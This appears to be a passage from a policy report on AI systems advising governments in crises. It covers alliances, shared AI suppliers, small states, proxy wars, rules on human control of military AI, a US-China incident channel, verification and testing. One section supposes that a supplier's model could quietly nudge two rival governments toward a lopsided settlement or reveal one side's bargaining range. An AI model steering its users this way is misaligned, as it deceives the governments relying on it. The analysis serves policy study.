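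Faster warning and faster attacks leave allies less time to consult each other. NATO has faced this problem before. Until 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies needed 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. As Soviet-bloc forces improved, the estimates fell to 14 days for the preparation and four for the decision. NATO responded partly by letting senior commanders order defensive measures without political approval. This saves time, but members that fear being dragged into a war lose some of their power to prevent it.

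Allies may also disagree about whether to trust an AI adviser. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of people in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. The survey covered the public rather than officials and predates modern chatbots, so the figures are a poor guide to governments today. Such disagreement is still a plausible problem, because one sceptical member can hold up an alliance that decides by consensus.

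Data may cause the most lasting disagreements among allies. Governments usually share finished intelligence reports that hide their sources, but AI systems need large amounts of raw data, such as original satellite images, which can reveal what a country's satellites can and cannot see. During the Vietnam War, American officials withheld intelligence from South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers would pass it on. If allies keep their best data for their own AI advisers, those advisers could reach different conclusions even if they used identical models.

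Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, which lets a system calculate a result from several countries' data without showing any of them the others' inputs. An alliance could use it to identify targets in pooled images. But when allies pool data, a rival could mislead them all by planting false data through the member with the weakest security. Lin-Greenberg offers these ideas as a framework for later research, and they remain untested.

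### When allies share a supplier

Disagreement between advisers is awkward, but it can prevent a mistake. Suppose two allies must agree on a demand to B, and each has an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time about whether B is tough or weak. If the advisers err independently, they disagree 32 per cent of the time. When B is tough with probability 0.6, the allies should gamble on demanding 0.9 only if both advisers report "weak". The chance of war is then 2.4 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the allies rely on a single adviser.

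If both allies use the same model on the same evidence, and it always makes the same mistakes, the second report adds nothing. The allies are in more danger if they do not realise this:

| Probability that B is tough | One adviser | Two independent advisers | Two copies that the allies think are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 3.4% | 17% |

The table shows the chance of war. In the second row, one report of "weak" still leaves a 59 per cent chance that B is tough, so the allies should make the safe demand of 0.7. Two independent reports would lower that chance to 26 per cent and justify a riskier demand. Allies who mistake one report for two independent ones therefore go to war 17 per cent of the time, when they would otherwise have kept the peace.

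These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published an estimate of how often allied governments' AI advisers make the same mistakes. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that shared suppliers and model families could make ministries and allies fail together, but they do not measure the risk. They add that secrecy makes it hard to find out how many states rely on the same few systems.

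Two allies that share an AI supplier would not always make the same mistake, since a model often contradicts itself when asked the same question again, as the nuclear benchmark showed. Allies with different suppliers could still make the same mistake if both companies trained their models on much the same text.

### When rivals share a supplier

A supplier that served both A and B could learn more about their dispute than either government knows. If A's officials ask the system whether to accept 0.52, and B's ask whether to concede 0.68, anyone who can read both questions can estimate the bargaining range. In theory, the supplier could then help both sides by suggesting 0.6, or help B by telling B how little A would accept.

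The supplier could also influence the result without revealing anything. Suppose its model gives both governments 0.55 as a reasonable share for A. If they settle on that share, A gets 0.05 less than it would from an even division of the gains from peace, but both governments see an ordinary compromise and neither has a reason to investigate.

These are possibilities rather than documented cases. How much a supplier can see depends on the contract and on who runs the computers. A government that runs its own copy of a model can keep its questions private, but any bias in the model remains. A company that favoured one customer would also risk losing the others. The company's home government may be a greater worry, because it may have a stake in the dispute and be able to pressure the company.

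### Small states

Small states have the most to gain from AI advice and perhaps the most to lose from depending on a supplier. Raja Mohan argues that major powers could once overwhelm smaller delegations with large teams of experts. A delegation of five with a "sovereign AI stack" might now match the analysis and drafting of a mission of 50, which would let small states shape agendas rather than just react to them.

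AI advisers could plausibly help small delegations with paperwork. A delegation of five cannot read every draft in a large conference, but an AI system can, and it can also suggest which other delegations might support an amendment. Finding partners is especially valuable to a small state when each country has one vote. In the three-state example, B cares only about C's vote and offer, not its size.

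But the large mission can use AI too, so the gap narrows only if AI helps a mission of five people more than it helps a mission of 50. Raja Mohan himself expects a wider gap between diplomatic services that are prepared for AI and those that are not. A small state with a cheap system might wrongly believe it had caught up, like the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's trading experiment.

Using the word "sovereign" also ignores much of the problem, because many small states would have to rent a foreign company's model. Pozniak and Sania note that dependence on a supplier can become hard to undo as a government builds its data and other systems around one product. Open-source software does not remove this dependence if a foreign company still runs the model behind it.

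How much a state would concede to keep its AI system depends on how well it could bargain without the system. Suppose a small state would get 0.53 of a prize with its own staff and 0.58 with AI. If the supplier's government threatens to cut off the system during the talks, the state might concede up to 0.05 to keep it, which would leave it no worse off than before it had AI. But if the state has let its experienced staff go and would now get only 0.51 alone, it might concede 0.07 and end up worse off than if it had never bought the system.

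A small state can therefore protect itself by keeping people who can do an AI adviser's work, even if the AI usually does it better. Expertise can also bring influence. Lin-Greenberg points to Estonia, which is small and militarily weak but played a leading role in shaping NATO's doctrine on cyber warfare because it knew the subject well.

### How small wars draw in great powers

A small state's mistakes can also spread through its alliances. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate the danger by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often they fail to defuse it. They think military AI in general is somewhat likely to raise the risk of great-power war through alliances and proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing local forces,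 but that the increase may be small.

The main evidence against the claim that proxy wars draw their patrons into direct war is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues credit good crisis management, which relied on established communication channels, hours to decide, and enough distance between patrons and clients to contain a local clash. They fear that AI will weaken these safeguards, but accept that it could also improve early warning.

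The Cold War record cannot show whether proxy wars were unlikely to cause a superpower war or the superpowers were lucky. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 7 per cent chance of causing a superpower war, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984 are evidence of how nuclear war might have started by accident, not of how often proxy wars nearly spread.

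An AI adviser could make a deal harder to reach by misjudging whether a patron will fight, though Kempkey and colleagues do not study AI advisers. Suppose B's adviser expects a great power to help B, and A's adviser expects it to stay out. The two states may then disagree so much about who would win that they cannot find a deal, even if both advisers count A's and B's forces correctly. The Philippines and China, for example, could disagree about whether the United States would honour its defence treaty with the Philippines after a clash at Second Thomas Shoal.

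An AI adviser that predicts what allies will do from their past behaviour is most likely to be wrong when alliances are changing. Russia had long been Armenia's main protector, but by the time Azerbaijan attacked in 2023, the war in Ukraine had weakened Russia's commitment. A system trained mainly on data from earlier decades might have wrongly predicted that Russia would help Armenia.

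## National and international rules on AI advice in crises

Governments have adopted several rules meant to keep people in control of military AI. Most concern who may order or fire a weapon, so a leader who followed bad advice from an AI system would usually not break them. Internal government procedures, such as testing and record-keeping, address bad advice more directly.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

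Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy applies only to the US government. It eases the problem of speed by ruling out a machine that launches before anyone can intervene. But the human action it protects comes after the president has decided. A president who ordered a strike because an AI adviser had mistaken an exercise for an attack would comply with section 1638, as long as officers carried out the order themselves.

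In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of enforcement, and the two leaders did not define control. If each government believed the other, neither would have to fear an automated launch, but neither can verify that the other is keeping humans in control.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover advice. It put similar wording in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before other states endorsed the text that November. The phrase returned in 2024 in a document from an international summit in Seoul.

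Even this wording is easy to satisfy, since an analyst who forwards a machine's summary without reading the messages it summarizes is arguably "involved" in informing the president. A rule against biased advice would have to require someone who has seen the evidence to check the summary.

### Broader declarations on military AI

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration, which is not legally binding. They agreed to test military AI for clearly defined uses, to train its users to be less prone to automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These measures address biased advice, and the State Department has said that the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. But the declaration is about armed forces, so it probably does not cover a foreign minister's home-made assistant or a chatbot that a president consults in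 private.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar principles with shrinking support. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul document in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The signatories backed testing, training, clear chains of command and some sharing of information about national oversight.

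The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In late 2025, more than 100 states supported a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. Both resolutions are only recommendations.

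### A channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text that refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text it quotes refers to AI. The difference is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble if one side later argued that it did not have to report an incident because the system involved was not "super intelligence".

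Neither the United States nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident for their planned AI incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie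 Sisson said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

None of these examples involves advice. If A's adviser misread B's exercise as an attack and A's leader mobilised, no machine would have broken into anything, and A might not discover the mistake until later. The channel could still help if A used it to ask B about the exercise before mobilising.

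A call eases the problem of private information only if the other side believes the caller. Suppose an AI agent from B breaks into A's power grid, and A thinks it equally likely that B ordered the attack or lost control of the agent. B would report a real accident 90 per cent of the time, but would also describe a deliberate attack as an accident 60 per cent of the time. After the call, A should put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. If B also had to send the agent's logs, and could produce convincing fakes after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. But the logs would reveal a lot about B's technology, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

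China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports.

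The main reported result was an understanding about military AI. After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is his own account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and not a joint text. In the same interview he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", which is much broader. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI must always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

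If Bessent's account is right, the understanding extends the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to all major operations. It does not cover AI advice, because a president who launches an invasion on a chatbot's recommendation still meets the requirement that a human be involved.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Force | Problem it mainly eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (2024) | United States | Policy stated in a law | Speed |
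| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | United States and China | Political promise | Speed |
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states | Not binding | Biased advice |
| REAIM document (2026) | 35 states | Not binding | Biased advice |
| UN resolutions (2024, 2025) | All UN members | Recommendation | None directly |
| Incident channel (2026) | United States and China | Political promise | Private information |
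| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | United States and China | Political promise, reported by Bessent | Speed |

The arrangements in the table do little to solve commitment problems, because none of them lets a state detect a broken promise or imposes a penalty large enough to deter one.

### Telling a rival what will never be automated

Confidence-building measures are small steps that reduce fear between rivals without limiting their forces much. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and to do the same if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover AI systems that interpret such warnings. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states agree on how to handle incidents between autonomous vehicles, similar to the 1972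 US-Soviet agreement on encounters between their navies.

States could also exchange lists of decisions that they will never automate. If state A's list included retaliation for an attack on a satellite, state B would know that a collision in orbit could not trigger A's missiles before officials had a chance to call each other. But B would also learn which of A's decisions will be slow, and might suspect that A has automated everything else. A state that relies on the threat of automatic retaliation would refuse to share such a list.

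Slower procedures can ease a commitment problem if both sides adopt them. In the running example, A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and no division of the prize kept both sides from attacking. Suppose both states agree to keep their forces at lower readiness and require several officials to confirm any attack order, which changes the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.55. A will then keep the peace if it gets at least 0.55 of the prize, and B will do so if A gets no more than 0.65. Any division within that range prevents an attack, although each side would still gain by secretly keeping its forces ready.

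China, Russia and the United States may soon have a forum for such measures. Their leaders agreed in Shenzhen to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). The article's summary of their declaration mentions no commitment on AI.

### Verifying limits on advisers

A ban on AI advice would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which satellites can count. Suppose state A promises that no AI system will advise its leaders on whether to use force. To confirm this, state B would have to examine every system that A's senior officials can consult, including those on their phones, and the instructions and documents each one receives. B would also need records of what the officials asked, because the same model can summarise speeches and recommend an air strike. Even then, A's leader could consult a commercial chatbot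 that the inspectors did not know about.

These records would reveal the least A would accept, what A knows about B, and how A learned it. A would therefore resist inspection most during a crisis, when B would most want reassurance.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concern the training of very large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could in principle count the chips or check records of their computations. A finished model needs far less hardware to run, so a ministry could hide a banned AI adviser on a few machines.

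Pozniak and Sania suggest ways to examine an AI system without exposing everything about it, including published descriptions with sensitive details removed, invented scenarios that contain no classified data, and secure facilities where auditors can run tests. They mainly have in mind governments scrutinising systems they buy from companies, but rival states could adapt the idea. Nuclear scientists have designed instruments called information barriers, which measure a warhead and display only whether it matches an agreed template. States A and B could build a sealed computer that tests A's adviser on 1,000 invented crises and displays only whether it ever recommended attacking first.

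A could cheat by loading a tamer model into the sealed computer. To prevent a later switch, B could ask for a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the model's file and changes if the file does. The fingerprint would prove that A had tested the declared model, but A's leaders could still consult other models.

For now, rivals have a better chance of verifying that a person must launch a missile than of verifying whether the idea to launch it came from an AI. State B's inspectors could watch two of state A's officers carry out a launch procedure by hand without learning anything about A's diplomatic position. However, the inspectors might miss a hidden connection that bypassed the officers.

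### Testing an adviser before using it

A government can improve its own AI advisers without a rival's cooperation, but it needs good tests, and Pozniak and Sania found few public ones. They collected research on AI and related policy published between 2018 and April 2026 and screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract. A keyword search produced 1,370 candidates, which they sorted with help from language models and checked partly by hand. Only 12 papers, about 0.015 per cent of the records, evaluated AI on foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world tasks, including studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues. The other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

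The true number is probably higher than five. The CFPD benchmark, for example, appears in their references but isn't among the five. They also checked 500 records that the search would have excluded and found no missed papers. But if those records were a random sample, there could still be a few hundred missed papers among the more than 78,000 excluded. Governments may also have secret tests. The main conclusion still holds, because even several times as many papers would be a small literature for systems that already reach leaders.

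They also criticise most existing tests for rewarding a good price or a win while ignoring whether an agreement would last or how the negotiators built trust. Real diplomatic records would make better tests, but governments are least willing to release those.

One proposal is to test AI models on bounded tasks, each with a clear output that an official can check, instead of asking whether a model is good at foreign policy. Its five examples are mapping the actors in a dispute and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft language, and tracking compliance with an agreement. For each task, the testers would write down what the system receives and what the human does. They would also specify which parts of the answer they can score directly, which they would leave to experts, and which they would treat as unresolvable. They would then compare people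 working alone, the model working alone, and both together.

Testing options separately would reveal the flaw in the menu in this report's first section, which offered A's leader only 0.45, 0.75 or war. One proposed criterion is whether the menu includes alternatives that do not escalate. A tester who had set war's costs at 0.1 for each side could check for a proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, the range both sides would prefer to war.

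A system can pass a separate test for each task and still produce bad advice, because officials have to combine the results. If five tasks each go right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five go right only 77 per cent of the time. Some critics think that foreign policy should have no benchmarks, since someone has to decide whose goals count as success. Pozniak and Sania accept this objection to overall rankings of diplomatic skill, but it is weaker against checks of whether a summary cites its sources correctly. They warn that better tests could also help governments build systems for coercion and deception.

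### Second opinions, records and responsibility

A second adviser could look for evidence against the first. Suppose B is tough with probability 0.6 and A's adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, reports "weak". On that report alone, A would demand 0.9, and the overall chance of war would be 12 per cent. Suppose a second system must then argue that B is tough, citing documents that officials can check. It finds evidence that looks convincing 70 per cent of the time if B is tough and 20 per cent of the time if B is weak. When it finds such evidence, the chance that B is tough rises to about 57 per cent, so A makes the safe demand. The overall chance of war falls to 3.6 per cent, and A's expected payoff rises very slightly.

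A second AI system that always argues against the first helps A only through the evidence it finds, since it would disagree whatever the first one concluded. If both systems use the same model, they may miss the same documents. Leaders can also learn to ignore the second system. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments, but the unit did not prevent another surprise attack in October 2023.

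Good records would show whether an AI adviser deserves its influence. An official could save the question, the model's version and instructions, the answer, and what the government would have done without the advice. If the system predicts 200 times whether another state will reply by a deadline or accept a clause, the ministry can check how often it was right. This could expose an adviser that is no better than guessing, though a good record on these questions would not prove that the system can predict a war.

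Many organisations would by default record only the cases in which an official overruled the AI. Deferring to it would then be safer for the official's career, since the decision to follow bad advice would not be recorded. A fairer rule would require officials to give a reason for following an important recommendation as well as for rejecting one. The records would also need strong protection against theft.

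A named official should be responsible for each important estimate and have the time and authority to question it. Without that time and authority, the official's approval provides little scrutiny. Someone who approves 40 machine summaries a day, for example, will not read the messages behind them. A ministry could also protect rushed officials by deciding in advance that a missed deadline leads to a request for more time instead of automatic approval.

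None of this helps if the leader consults an AI system outside the procedure. Officials cannot stop a president from talking to a chatbot, but they could have staff routinely check any AI answer the president wants to use in a decision about force.

### The cost of strict limits

The strongest argument against such rules is that a rival may not follow them. According to Business Standard, Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. At the REAIM summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits but fears being the only one to accept them.

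A complete ban on AI advisers would make a state's assessments less accurate and would not reliably make peace more likely. In the earlier model, giving up the adviser leaves A worse off by 0.04 of the prize on average. It prevents some wars if B is probably tough, but raises the chance of war from 8 to 40 per cent if B is probably weak. A government would have good reason to break such a ban, and its rival could not verify compliance.

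Most of the procedures described here have much smaller drawbacks. Testing happens before a crisis, and a state that discards an inaccurate adviser gains an advantage over a rival that keeps one. It makes sense for a state to adopt these measures even if no other state does.

Checks during a crisis take time, but AI may save more time than they use. In the earlier example, missiles arrived in 20 minutes, and AI cut the time needed to identify them from 8 minutes to 2. Spending 5 minutes on a second adviser and a human review would leave the leader 13 minutes, one more than without any AI. If the missiles arrived in 10 minutes, the same checks would leave only 3 minutes. A state in that position would probably skip the checks, unless its rival also agreed to keep its missiles further away or at lower readiness.
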